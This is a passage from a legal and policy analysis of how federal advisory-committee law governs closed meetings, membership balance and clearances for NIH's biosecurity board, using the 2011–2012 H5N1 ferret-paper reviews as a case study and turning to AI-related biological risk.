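Exemption 9(B) has the broadest wording, but courts have read it narrowly. In July 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced open meetings on its next budget, then voted to close them, arguing that publicity would frustrate its plans. It turned away a representative of Common Cause, an open-government group, but admitted two other members of the public.

Common Cause sued over this meeting and two closed sessions the following year. The wording of exemption 9(B) did not settle what counts as frustrating an action, so the D.C. Circuit turned to four examples in congressional committee reports. Exporters who heard that an agency was planning an embargo could ship their goods before it began. Publicity might wreck a merger that needed the agency's approval, weaken the agency's position in wage talks with its own staff, or raise the price of land it wanted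 to buy. In all four examples, the agency had final responsibility for the action, and people outside the federal government's management could respond to the news in ways that damaged the government's regulatory or financial interests.

The commission instead wanted to keep the White House budget office from learning how the agency padded its requests and which cuts it would accept. The court held that this was a contest between parts of the government and that no private party could take advantage of the disclosure. It ordered the commission to release the transcripts of both 1981 sessions.

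Judge Green applied this interpretation to advisory committees in the National Economic Commission case. She did not rule out exemption 9(B) for them, but the agency has to justify closure item by item. The Department of Justice had earlier advised that, for an advisory committee, the proposed action must be one that an agency or the President would take. NSABB's plan to recommend something would therefore not be enough to invoke the exemption unless the government itself was considering an action.

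Some hazardous discussions do meet the test. Suppose NIH hosts a public data set and is considering restricting access because someone could use the data to train a dangerous biological design tool. If the board discussed the proposal in an open session, anyone watching could download the data before the restriction took effect. This closely resembles the embargo example, with files in place of goods. NIH would also have final responsibility for the decision.

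It is less certain that exemption 9(B) covers a request to a scientific journal. When NIH cited the exemption for the December 2011 conference call on the H5N1 papers, the government could ask the scientists and journals to withhold details but could not order them to. A challenger could have argued that the final decision belonged to the journals. NIH could have answered that the request was itself a government action, and that discussing the details in public would have defeated its purpose. NIH's argument seems stronger to the extent that the details were not already public, but *Common Cause* gives the challenger some support.

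Exemption 9(B) does not apply once the agency has disclosed the content or nature of its proposal, or if the law requires the agency to disclose that information before taking final action. It also covers only "premature" disclosure, which suggests that the need for secrecy is temporary. For example, the reason for keeping a planned embargo or land purchase secret has usually gone once the embargo is in force or the government has bought the land. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous may be just as hazardous years after NIH has made its decision, and by then exemption 9(B) is a poor basis for keeping the record of the discussion private.

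### Information that is dangerous but fits no exemption

No exemption covers unclassified, non-proprietary information merely because it is dangerous, so NIH currently has no sound basis for closing a session on the two-page summary. A government lawyer could still try to fit the summary under an exemption in two ways.

One option is to classify the summary. The government does not control the five papers, but it controls the summary because NIH staff wrote it. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals a connection that meets the standard for classification and that the separate facts do not reveal. The summary seems to fit that description, since its whole value to an attacker is in the connection between the papers. An official would still have to describe the expected damage to national security and explain why the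 ban on classifying basic science did not apply, which might be possible if the hazard were serious enough.

Classification would do little to stop someone outside the government from reading the same five papers and drawing the same conclusion. It also works only when officials recognize a danger beforehand, not when a board member first notices it during an open discussion.

The other way is to attach a proposal to the summary and use exemption 9(B). NIH might draft a restriction on funding for a certain kind of project and ask the board to review it together with the summary. But under Judge Green's decision, NIH would have to explain specifically how an open session would frustrate the restriction. If learning of the restriction early would not help researchers evade it, the danger of the summary itself would not justify closing the session under 9(B), because the exemption protects the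 proposed action. NIH would need a proposal that people could get around if they had advance notice, like the one for the data set.

In practice, NIH might succeed in closing the session on weaker grounds than these, because someone would have to sue to stop it and seven days' notice leaves little time for that. The plaintiffs in the National Economic Commission case won an order three days before the scheduled meeting, but they were disputing the secrecy of economic forecasts. A judge might be much more reluctant to open a discussion that the health department said could help someone cause an epidemic, even though the department would bear the burden of proof. Agencies may therefore have more freedom than the text gives them, but an official who signs the determination has to cite an exemption that applies, whether or not anyone is likely to sue.

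These rules also affect when NIH can consult the board in private. If NIH waits until it has a specific restriction in mind, it may be able to close the session under exemption 9(B). If it asks at the outset whether the connection between the five papers is dangerous and what the government should do about it, there is no proposed action for disclosure to frustrate, so it would have to ask in public unless officials first classified the summary. Outside advice would be most useful at that earlier stage, before officials had settled on an answer.

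## Balanced membership, conflicts of interest and security clearances

Who sits on the NSABB matters more when it meets in closed session, because there is no audience to question the evidence. FACA's rules on membership are shorter and vaguer than its rules on meetings and documents.

### The rule on balance

The rules on balance and independence in 5 U.S.C. 1004 are written mainly for Congress. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5* (2024), a bill that creates an advisory committee must require its membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee will perform. The bill must also ensure that the advice reflects the committee's independent judgment, without inappropriate influence from the appointing authority or any special interest. The President and agency heads must follow the same guidelines, where applicable, when they create a committee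 themselves.

Balance in points of view is different from balance in functions. A board of 25 virologists with widely differing views would still be poorly equipped to assess an AI model. A board made up of engineers from one AI company would understand the model, but its members would probably have similar opinions about restricting it.

The Act does not specify which points of view count or how many seats each should get. In 1972 the House committee gave the example of an unbalanced panel that was to design a national questionnaire on industrial waste but drew its members mainly from industry and left out conservation and clean-water groups. Representative John Monagan, who supported the bill, wanted panels advising the Institutes of Health to include people other than scientists and physicians.

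### Experts and representatives

The ethics rules for a committee member depend on why the agency appointed them. A special government employee is an outsider the government appoints part-time for their own expert judgment. A representative speaks for a group, such as an industry or a trade union.

Special government employees must disclose their finances, and a criminal statute bars them from taking part in particular matters that would affect their own financial interests or their employer's. Federal ethics regulations, however, allow an advisory committee member to discuss a general policy that affects their employer only as one of a class, such as a rule for all AI developers. That exception does not cover the member's own stock in the company, and AI companies often pay staff partly in stock.

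Representatives are not government employees, so these conflict-of-interest laws do not apply to them. An agency expects a member from a trade association to argue for the industry's interests. The main protection against one-sided advice is to also appoint members who will challenge those arguments.

An agency can therefore avoid conflict screening by calling its experts representatives. Nazzaro (2008) told Congress in GAO testimony, *Issues Related to the Independence and Balance of Advisory Committees*, that some agencies had inappropriately appointed most or all of a committee's members as representatives. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, adds in *Twisted Advice* that members with a single point of view dominated many of the representative committees GAO examined.

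NIH does not have this option with NSABB, because the board's charter requires every voting member to be eligible to serve as a special government employee and to serve as an individual expert. A member who worked for an AI company would have to give a personal scientific judgment, not the company's position, though colleagues might still have the employer in mind. The first item of business at NSABB's February 2022 meeting included conflict-of-interest disclosures, according to the minutes.

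### How far courts enforce balance

In the late 1980s, an Agriculture Department committee advised the government on how to judge whether food was safe based on the microbes in it. Its members included six federal employees, two professors and two food researchers, according to Quimbee's *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee*, a case summary for law students. Public Citizen and other advocacy groups sued because nobody on the committee represented consumers.

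In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (1989), the three D.C. Circuit judges each wrote a separate opinion. Judge Silberman thought that courts could not decide a claim that a committee's membership was unbalanced, because the relevant points of view are practically endless and choosing among them is a political task. Judge Friedman thought that courts could decide it, but that work this technical did not need a consumer advocate. Judge Edwards agreed that courts could decide it and would have ruled for the consumer groups. The government won by two votes to one, but a different majority, Friedman and Edwards, thought the balance rule enforceable.

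Edwards argued that food standards involve policy choices as well as science. The government said that two members, a Florida agriculture official and a scientist from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), represented consumers. Edwards disagreed, because Congress had worried that industry would sway officials. He also wanted judges to infer a member's point of view from employment and background rather than examine each member's opinions.

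Ten years later, Judge Jerry Smith wrote the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Cargill, Incorporated v. United States* (1999), a dispute over a study of miners' health. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, planned a seven-year study of diesel exhaust in 14 mines. A court stopped its first review panel because the agency had not followed FACA, so NIOSH gave the review to an existing advisory board. Mine operators objected that this board knew too little about diesel and was too close to the government. Eight members held active grants totaling more than $4 million from the two agencies behind the study. Two members, who may have been among those eight, were negotiating for jobs with regulators whose powers might grow if the study found that diesel was dangerous.

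The court still found the board acceptable. Smith reasoned that checking a study's design was a scientific task and did not require a seat for mine management. If the government excluded every scientist who had taken its money, it would lose many of the best qualified. The job negotiations troubled the court more, since a person is most open to influence while seeking a job. But two members out of fifteen were not enough to show a violation. A challenger has to offer some evidence that the membership is biased, and the agency's failure to ask the challenger to suggest an expert is not enough.

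The mine operators did establish that a committee balanced for its old work may not be balanced for a new assignment. The court said that agencies could otherwise evade the Act by writing very broad charters. This matters for NSABB, whose charter suggests 21 fields of expertise, including food production and export controls, but not computer science or AI. None of the five voting members on its roster has a job title that involves AI. NIH could answer that the Fifth Circuit accepted general scientific expertise for the diesel study, but that answer would be weaker if the board were asked how to test AI models for their ability to help with dangerous biology.

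NIH would also struggle to describe the AI assignment as purely technical. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit accepted a committee made up almost entirely of corporate executives, because its task was to apply business methods to federal costs. A trial judge later found that the committee was unbalanced where it had strayed into policy on food benefits, because no member represented the recipients. NSABB's assignment includes options for screening users of AI models and restricting access to the models. These are policy choices that affect researchers and companies, which may want very different things.

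A plaintiff who proves a violation may still not get much. In *Cargill*, the only violation was that NIOSH had filed the board's charter with the wrong House committee. The Fifth Circuit thought some court order was appropriate even for a lapse that seemed trivial, but that courts should forbid an agency to use a committee's work only as a last resort. The result may also depend on where the plaintiff sues. Smith noted that trial judges in Washington had declined to review balance in 1992 and 1996, despite the two votes for enforceability in 1989.

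### The vaccine committee ruling

In March 2026 a federal judge went much further in a case about the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the CDC on vaccines. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had removed all 17 members and chosen replacements. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued.

It was not obvious that FACA applied to ACIP. In *Scheduling Order* (Murphy, 2026), Judge Brian Murphy of the federal district court in Massachusetts asked both sides to address a 2025 Supreme Court decision about a similar health panel. According to that decision, the panel stopped being an advisory committee once Congress gave it power to issue binding recommendations. Murphy later applied FACA to ACIP. FACA would apply more clearly to NSABB, because NSABB can only advise.

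On 16 March Murphy found that the medical groups were likely to win. They had standing to sue because the department had removed them from ACIP's working groups, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). On the requirement for balanced membership, Murphy reasoned that a committee of non-experts could not represent the fairly balanced views of the relevant scientific community, according to the health-care journal AJMC (2026). His order suspended 13 appointments, all the new committee's votes and a January overhaul of the immunization schedule, according to the American Association of Immunologists' *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul* (2026).

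Under this reasoning, a committee cannot be balanced without expertise, because people who do not know a field cannot represent the disagreements within it, however varied their opinions. The same objection would apply to an agency that tried to avoid conflicts of interest by appointing people with no connection to AI.

The government appealed only the block on the 13 appointees. In June, its lawyers Woodward and Zorn (2026) told the First Circuit in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". The court heard the case on 6 October. Raymond (2026) reported for Reuters in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* that Chief Judge David Barron could find no explanation in the order of why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees. No decision had been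 reported by early December.

Barron's doubts were about the remedy, so the government could win without any ruling on what "fairly balanced" means. Murphy's finding is also preliminary. ACIP did not meet between the March order and the October hearing, and had cancelled two meetings. Someone who sued over NSABB's membership might get a similar result, which would be bad for a board that already seems dormant.

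### Who can hear a classified briefing

FACA requires a balanced membership, but some members may be unable to attend classified sessions. Executive Order 13526 limits access to classified information to people who have been officially found eligible, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need to know the information. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, which excludes many people who work on AI. Former officials and defence contractors are more likely than university biologists or patients' advocates to have a clearance already. The group that an intelligence officer briefs can therefore be less balanced than the full board that the health secretary appointed.

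NSABB's 2024 charter calls for expertise in national security and suggests intelligence and military biodefence among the other fields, but it does not mention clearances. The secretary can therefore choose from a wide range of candidates, including people without clearances. As a result, NIH cannot assume that every member could attend a classified session.

The charter's quorum rule also complicates classified sessions. The board needs a majority of its voting members, not counting anyone who has withdrawn because of a conflict, with no similar exception for members without clearances. With five voting members, at least three would apparently need clearances before the board could act in a classified session. The charter also gives non-voting seats to eight federal bodies, including the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Their representatives probably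 hold clearances, so officials could easily outnumber outside advisers in these sessions.

NIH could require every member to get a clearance, but the executive branch decides who receives one and courts rarely second-guess it. That would give officials another way to keep a critic off the board, although the Act is supposed to protect advice from the influence of the officials who appoint members. A member who disagreed with the board's advice might also be unable to explain why in public if the reasons were classified.

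Whenever a committee meets in closed session, the public can find out who the members are and where they work, but not whether they heard both sides. The balance rule covers members but not the people who brief them, so a well-balanced board can still receive one-sided evidence. NSABB member Michael Osterholm made roughly this complaint about a closed meeting on the H5N1 papers in 2012. Edwards's method of judging balance by members' employment is crude, but outsiders can apply it without knowing what anyone said.

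### When the experts work for the developers

Before a company releases an AI model, the people who know most about it are usually the company's own staff and the testers it has let in. This makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid than in *Cargill*. Many laboratories can study the same virus, and a scientist with an NIH grant can usually disagree with NIH and keep their job. An AI engineer's salary and stock depend much more directly on whether the company can sell its model, and perhaps nobody outside the company has used it.

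NIH could appoint the engineer and waive the conflict. Under the arrangement CSPI describes, an agency may do this if it first documents why the need for the scientist's expertise outweighs the conflict. The board would gain someone who could spot a badly designed test. But the engineer would still have an interest in the outcome, and if the session were closed, outsiders could not judge whether that interest had affected the advice. Rival companies might also refuse to share unpublished results with a board that included a competitor's employee.

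The engineer could instead withdraw from any item that involved the employer. That works when the board is discussing one company's model and has other members who understand such models. If no other member understands them, the engineer leaves when the board most needs the expertise. Withdrawals can also leave very few people to decide. If two of NSABB's five members withdrew, the quorum would be two of the remaining three.

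The board could also hear from company staff without giving them a vote. The staff could present their results, answer questions and leave before the members deliberated. The charter already provides for consultants who advise the board's subcommittees but cannot vote. But company staff would still choose which results to show, and the balance rule would not require NIH to invite one of the company's critics as well.

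Government evaluators have no stake in the company's sales, and some may already hold clearances. NSABB's assignment cites draft guidance on the misuse of AI models from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Commerce is not one of the eight bodies with a guaranteed seat, but the health secretary can add it. Evaluators may still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. They may also be reluctant to criticize their own administration's AI policy in front of colleagues from other agencies.

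NIH would probably do best to have government evaluators present the evidence, company engineers answer questions about it, and only members with no stake in any developer deliberate. Those members would have to know enough about AI to challenge the evaluators and the engineers. Some people in universities and some former company employees who have sold their stock would qualify, but NIH would need to recruit them before it gave the board the evidence, and screening them for conflicts and clearances could take months.

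## The H5N1 bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012

In late 2011 NIH asked NSABB to review two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The board's members thought key details in both were too dangerous to publish and recommended withholding them, but they reversed that advice a little over three months later. No agency had classified the papers, and their authors were academic scientists who wanted to publish. The case is therefore a good test of what FACA lets a board keep private and how useful that privacy is.

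### Two experiments with ferrets

H5N1 rarely infects people, but in December 2011 the World Health Organization (WHO) put the death rate among those infected at about 60%. The virus had hardly ever spread between people, and scientists did not know whether it could evolve to do so easily. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison each led a team that altered H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. NIH funded both projects.

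The results showed that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, which gave governments more reason to prepare for a natural pandemic. But anyone who wanted to start a pandemic could also learn from them that the attempt might work, and a skilled reader could have learned how from the methods. In Bostrom's terms, the results alone were an idea hazard and the methods were a data hazard.

The basic result was public before NSABB saw either paper. According to an online timeline of the affair, *H5N1*, Fouchier gave a keynote talk at a European influenza conference in mid-September 2011. Scientific American covered his work on 19 September as a public health story. A week later New Scientist wrote about how easily someone could engineer an H5N1 pandemic. Fouchier told NIH and the Dutch government about the research at the end of the month, and NIH asked for the board's review soon afterwards.

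The New Scientist article is an especially clear example of an attention hazard, and no advisory committee was involved in it.

### The first review

NSABB's list of past meetings, as of October 2012, shows only one meeting of the full board in the second half of 2011, a closed conference call on 15 December. NIH did not mention H5N1 in its notice of the call, but it is fairly safe to infer that the call concerned the papers, because NIH announced the board's recommendations five days later. The members had probably done most of the work beforehand, by reading alone and talking in smaller groups, which FACA does not generally treat as committee meetings.

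NIH's announcement of 20 December appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), along with most of the other official statements. The board wanted *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to explain the purpose of the work and the precautions they had taken. The health department agreed and passed the advice on to the authors and editors. Both journals voluntarily held the papers back.

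Twenty-two members then explained the decision in a signed article in Science on 31 January 2012. They wrote that it had been unanimous, that the potential harm was "of unusually high magnitude" and that nobody had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before. They also admitted that judging the risk required assumptions about who might want to misuse the work, what those people could do and how well the public could cope with an outbreak. Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, mention a further worry that full publication would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses and so make an accidental release more likely.

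FACA did not require an article like that. The article explained the board's reasoning to outsiders better than the agenda or the legal notice did, although they could not compare the reasoning with the manuscripts.

By then the authors and other H5N1 researchers had agreed to pause some of their experiments for 60 days. NIH and other federal agencies said they would observe the pause too.

### The plan to give the details to selected scientists

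The December recommendation depended on managed access, in which the public would see a summary and vetted people would receive the sensitive details. Those details might help a laboratory tracking bird flu in the wild recognize a dangerous change in the virus. NIH said in its December statement that the government was setting up a secure way to share them with people who had a legitimate need.

No such system existed at the time, and the government did not manage to build one. Many of the people with the strongest case for seeing the details worked abroad, in countries where H5N1 was circulating. Someone would have had to decide which of them to trust, and to deal with the governments of anyone they refused access.

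The two teams had received their flu samples through a WHO network that countries used to share them. In May 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, WHO's member states adopted a framework under which countries that share viruses should also share in the benefits of research on them. On 30 December, WHO warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine that agreement. A country that had supplied samples might well have objected if American officials decided whether its scientists could read the results.

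Export law was another obstacle. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) noted that American and Dutch rules both restrict sending sensitive technical information abroad. (Michael Osterholm, a member of NSABB, directed CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota centre.) American export rules generally exempt openly published research, so withholding the methods from a journal could make it harder to send them lawfully to a colleague abroad.

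In February 2012 WHO brought experts together in Geneva to discuss the two papers. They concluded that nobody could set up a restricted-sharing system quickly, and they favoured full publication. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought NIH should never have funded the research, doubted that restriction would have worked. He told Butler and Ledford that much of the information was already public and that the rest would probably leak online.

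Most of these obstacles arose because the government started late. It began when two finished papers were already waiting at the journals, and a list of approved laboratories, an agreement with WHO and a set of export licences would each take months to arrange. NSABB's members still wanted such a system after they changed their minds about the papers. In March the majority and the minority agreed that it was critically needed, because they expected more results that nobody should publish widely but that some health officials would have to see.

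### The meeting of 29 and 30 March 2012

The health department asked the board to review the papers again because the Geneva experts had seen data that were not public and both authors had since revised their papers. KFF Health News, summarizing an NPR report, said on 26 March that intelligence officials would give the members a classified briefing. On the morning the meeting began, Avian Flu Diary's *NSABB To Re-examine H5N1 Research Risks* (2012) quoted a Canadian Press story saying that both lead authors would speak. A member of the public could therefore have known the meeting's date, its subject and two of its speakers before it started.

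The best record of the two days is NSABB's six-page report, *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The department had asked the board to assess how the revised papers could be misused, weigh the risks and benefits of publishing them, and recommend whether to publish and how much. Members read the revised papers and questioned the authors. They also heard from public health officials, flu experts, journal editors, security specialists and people who oversaw H5N1 research, some of them from other countries. The report names only Fouchier and Kawaoka among the speakers.

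The members had three kinds of new evidence, the first of which was in the manuscripts. In January they had written that one of the altered viruses spread between mammals and remained highly pathogenic, meaning it still caused severe disease. Fouchier told reporters in London on 2 April that his revised paper made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). Bruce Alberts, the editor of Science, confirmed this in a statement. The majority of the board concluded that neither paper appeared to describe a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and that neither would help someone cause harm in the near term.

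The board also considered unpublished epidemiological information about how H5N1 was evolving in the field. It persuaded the majority that knowing about particular changes in the virus could help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines. In its short public statement of 30 March, NSABB (2012) mentioned "new evidence" on this point but did not describe it. Fouchier said that his paper would explain some of this evidence and that another forthcoming study would cover more.

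The classified briefing concerned security. The board's report does not describe what the officials told the members or how much it influenced them.

All 18 voting members recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after he made some scientific clarifications, which the report does not list. The minority thought he should not publish this material.

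The two sides disagreed about the facts as well as about how much risk to accept. The minority read the same manuscript and concluded that Fouchier's viruses did spread through the air and seemed as pathogenic as the original strain, so the paper would be directly useful to an attacker. They were less worried about Kawaoka's work because he had used less virulent strains. They also doubted the benefits, because viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, and officials who concentrated on the laboratory changes might miss more important ones. Surveillance systems at the time also could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread.

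The majority also cited a fear that if the United States held back information with possible health benefits, other countries would become less willing to cooperate on pandemic flu. This was a judgment about diplomacy, and NSABB's members were mostly scientists, but it may still have been right given WHO's warning in December.

On 29 March, the first day of the meeting, the government also published a new policy on dual-use research. It required federal agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). If an agency thought a project was still too risky after other precautions, it could classify the work, withdraw the money or ask the scientists to redact their results voluntarily. The board said this policy had informed its advice. Ebright called the advance reviews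 critically important, because nobody had raised the dangers of the two H5N1 studies until just before publication. He also complained that no independent body would check the agencies' reviews.

NIH's *Meeting of the NSABB to Review Manuscripts on H5N1 Transmissibility Research* (2012) explains that the board's advice then went to the NIH director and the health secretary, and that the secretary was to take a recommendation to the rest of the government. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

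### The legal ground for closing the doors

NIH cited exemption 9(B), which covers disclosures that would frustrate a proposed action, to close the December 2011 conference call. The exemptions it cited for the March 2012 meeting are unconfirmed because no Federal Register notice for that meeting has been found. The board's meeting list links to a notice for each of its earlier closed sessions, in 2005, 2007 and December 2011, but for March 2012 it links only to the public statement and the full recommendations. A notice should exist, since the Act requires one and NSABB's 2012 charter also provides for public notice of all meetings.

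Exemption 1 would have covered the intelligence briefing, but the briefing is very unlikely to have lasted two days. NIH would have needed a different reason to keep the public out while the members questioned Fouchier and Kawaoka about unclassified research.

If NIH relied on exemption 9(B) again, its case was weaker than in December, because the exemption does not protect a proposal that the agency has already disclosed. By March, newspapers had reported that the government was deciding whether two journals should withhold details, although the details were still secret.

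Exemption 4 would not have been much better, because NIH would have had to treat two academic papers as confidential commercial information while their authors were trying to publish them.

NSABB could probably have held some of its discussion in public. On 3 and 4 April, days after the closed meeting, the Royal Society in London held a conference on the same dispute and broadcast it live online. CIDRAP News listed both authors, an NSABB representative, biosecurity experts and editors from Science and Nature among the participants. They could discuss the risks and benefits in general terms without reading out the methods. NSABB had closed both days of its meeting, and as far as the report shows, this included any discussion of flu surveillance policy or international cooperation.

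### Osterholm's letter and the reply

Osterholm voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. On 12 April he wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government, and copied the other members. Someone leaked the letter, and Maher reported its contents four days later in the Nature article *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

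Osterholm alleged that officials had chosen the agenda and the speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought the meeting had relied too heavily on scientists who did this kind of flu research and had an interest in the result. He wrote that he had suggested several experts without such an interest, and that NIH had not invited them. The members had heard that the papers would help flu surveillance, but nobody who did front-line surveillance had been there to say whether that was true. He also called the classified briefing useless and one of the most incomplete he had ever attended.

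His most important complaint was that the board in effect had to choose between full publication and none. Officials had ruled out managed access before the meeting because they thought it too difficult. In December, all the members had supported a compromise between the two.

Patterson denied that her office had steered the board towards a "right answer". According to CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies*, she wrote that her office had received no suggestions from Osterholm for additional speakers, and that many members had told her the security briefing was thorough and helpful. NIH at first refused to give her reply to journalists, but released it in May after sharing it with Congress.

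Outsiders cannot settle most of this dispute. An email could prove whether Osterholm suggested speakers to Patterson's office, but no one seems to have published one in response to either letter. People without a clearance cannot judge the briefing. Both writers also had reasons to see the meeting as they did, since Osterholm had just lost a vote and Patterson was defending a meeting her own office had run.

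The result could have explanations other than a deliberately biased agenda. The manuscripts had changed, the authors had answered questions, and the twelve members in the majority were experienced and had been willing to defy much of their profession in December. A third of the board voted against Fouchier's paper after hearing the same speakers.

The loss of the middle option, redaction, is harder to dismiss. Officials had reason to drop it, since the Geneva experts had found no quick way to make it work. But a member who thought the details were moderately dangerous and the conclusions valuable could no longer vote to withhold only the details, and had to choose between publishing the whole paper and withholding all of it. The 12 to 6 vote therefore does not show how many members would still have preferred redaction if it had been available.

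NIH was also in an awkward position, whatever Patterson's intentions. It had funded both studies, ran the board reviewing them, and organized the meeting. FACA's balance rule did not help, because it does not cover invited speakers. The meeting was closed, and the first public objection came afterward, from a letter that its author had not meant to publish. If the meeting had been open, a surveillance expert in the audience could have objected within the hour that the promised benefits were exaggerated.

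Osterholm's letter may have been a committee record, because he had sent it to his fellow members. If so, the public had a right to inspect it without depending on a leak, unless a FOIA exemption applied.

### What stayed secret and what did not

Because the sessions were closed, the members could read the full manuscripts, see unpublished field data and hear classified intelligence without revealing any of it to an audience. They could also ask Fouchier about work he had not yet written up. The board probably could not have given useful advice on the papers in an open meeting.

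The methods stayed out of print temporarily because the authors and two journals, all outside the government, chose to wait. If Fouchier had posted his paper online in November 2011, the closed call in December would not have kept any of it secret. The Dutch government looked into using export controls to stop him from publishing, but NSABB and NIH had no comparable power over a paper that no agency had classified.

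Ebright told Butler and Ledford that information "not born classified can't be reborn as classified". That overstates the law, because officials can sometimes classify existing information that the government controls, but it is a fair description of this case. Before the review began, Fouchier had done the work in a Dutch laboratory, described the result at a conference and sent the manuscript to a journal.

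The subject of the research was never secret. Newspaper readers knew who the scientists were, where they worked, which virus they had altered and which animals they had used. From December, readers also knew that the government's advisers considered the methods dangerous. The board could hardly have avoided disclosing this, because it had to give the journals a reason for leaving out details. But a person looking for a way to cause a pandemic would have learned from the disclosure that a panel of experts, some with access to classified intelligence, took this method seriously.

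It is hard to say how much the board's advice contributed to the outcry over the papers. New Scientist had already drawn attention to the possibility of misuse, and the papers might have caused an outcry even if the journals had printed them in full. Still, a recommendation that the board itself called unprecedented was bound to make news. CityNews described the debate that followed as heated and protracted, with some critics arguing that nobody should have done the research and others that health officials needed all of the data.

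In its final report, the board also disclosed that it had advised Fouchier to leave certain additional information out of his paper because someone could conceivably misuse it directly. The board did not describe the information. But Osterholm had written in his letter that Fouchier had told the board about a further finding that was not in the manuscript, and had described in one sentence what it did. CIDRAP News compared the two documents and suggested that they referred to the same thing. Osterholm declined to comment.

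That episode is closer to the problem of the two-page summary than anything in the manuscripts is. A finding that had not been public came up in a closed session, and within three weeks outsiders knew that it existed, who had it and roughly why it mattered, but not the details. They learned this from a leak and from the board's published advice, which mentioned the finding because the members were trying to keep it out of print. That mention was a signalling hazard in Bostrom's terms. The members could have avoided it by giving Fouchier that part of their advice in private, but the public would then have known less about what the board had recommended.

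### What outsiders could check afterwards

Anyone could read the two votes and the reasons on each side. The minority's arguments take up most of a page in the board's report and are specific enough for a virologist to evaluate. Once the papers were published, other scientists could judge whether the majority or the minority had described Fouchier's virus correctly. Few closed government meetings produce a record that outsiders can check against the evidence.

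The public could check the board's reasons only because the board had recommended publication. If the six dissenting members had persuaded four more, the public would have had the board's reasons but no way to check them. Outside scrutiny is most needed when a board decides to withhold information, which is also when it is hardest to carry out.

The record of how the meeting ran is much thinner. The board usually posted an agenda, minutes and a webcast for its open meetings. By October it had posted none of these for the March 2012 meeting, although minutes may well exist, since agencies do not have to post them. Outsiders could not tell from what the board did publish who had spoken, how long the flu researchers had been given compared with the security experts, or how each member had voted. NSABB's charter requires an annual report for closed sessions, but the report can be brief. Its required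 contents include a list of members, the committee's functions, and the dates and places of its meetings.

A reader could have tested a good part of Osterholm's complaint with just an attendance list and an agenda, by counting the speakers who worked on altered flu viruses and checking whether anyone worked in surveillance and whether managed access was on the agenda. Neither document would have needed to include any information about how to alter a virus.

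### The 1918 virus

The board had held a similar closed review once before, in September 2005, when it was three months old. It considered research on the reconstructed influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The board's meeting list includes a closed teleconference on 29 September 2005, headed "Review of Confidential Information". Neither the list nor NIH's *Office of Biotechnology Activities, Office of the Director; Notice of Meeting* (2005) identifies the 1918 virus as the subject, so the connection again depends on the date. The research appeared in Science and Nature the following week.

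NIH published the notice on 18 October, 19 days after the meeting, and explained that the health secretary had determined that advance notice was not possible. The secretary's authority to decide this is doubtful, because the Act gives that power only to the President. The delay did have a practical advantage, because nobody could learn from the Federal Register that the board was about to discuss something sensitive, and the research was already in the journals when the notice appeared.

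NIH closed the 2005 meeting under exemptions 4 and 6, the ones it cites for grant reviews. In December 2011 it cited exemption 9(B) instead. Both times, the members' task was apparently to read unpublished research and decide whether it was too dangerous to publish. The change suggests that NIH's lawyers were looking for whichever exemption came closest to fitting.

A notice published after the meeting would have made little difference to the H5N1 review. Fouchier had presented his results at a conference, and two magazines had reported on them, before NIH asked the board for advice.

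## What a board would need to know about AI and biology, and the risk of saying it in public

NSABB's members would need to know roughly how much AI models help with dangerous biology, whom they help and how well the companies' safeguards work before advising on whether to screen users or restrict access to the models. They would need much less detail than the people who test the models have.

The information falls into five levels, generally from least to most dangerous to disclose: general trends, test scores, which model helps with which kind of task, failures of a named safeguard, and designs or instructions. The boundaries between levels are blurry, and companies and newspapers have already published examples from the first four.

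### General trends

Newspaper readers already know a good deal about where the technology is going. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), an Axios article, reported that a Stanford team had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. Axios described this as the first use of the technology to create an organism not seen in nature. The article also cited a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years.

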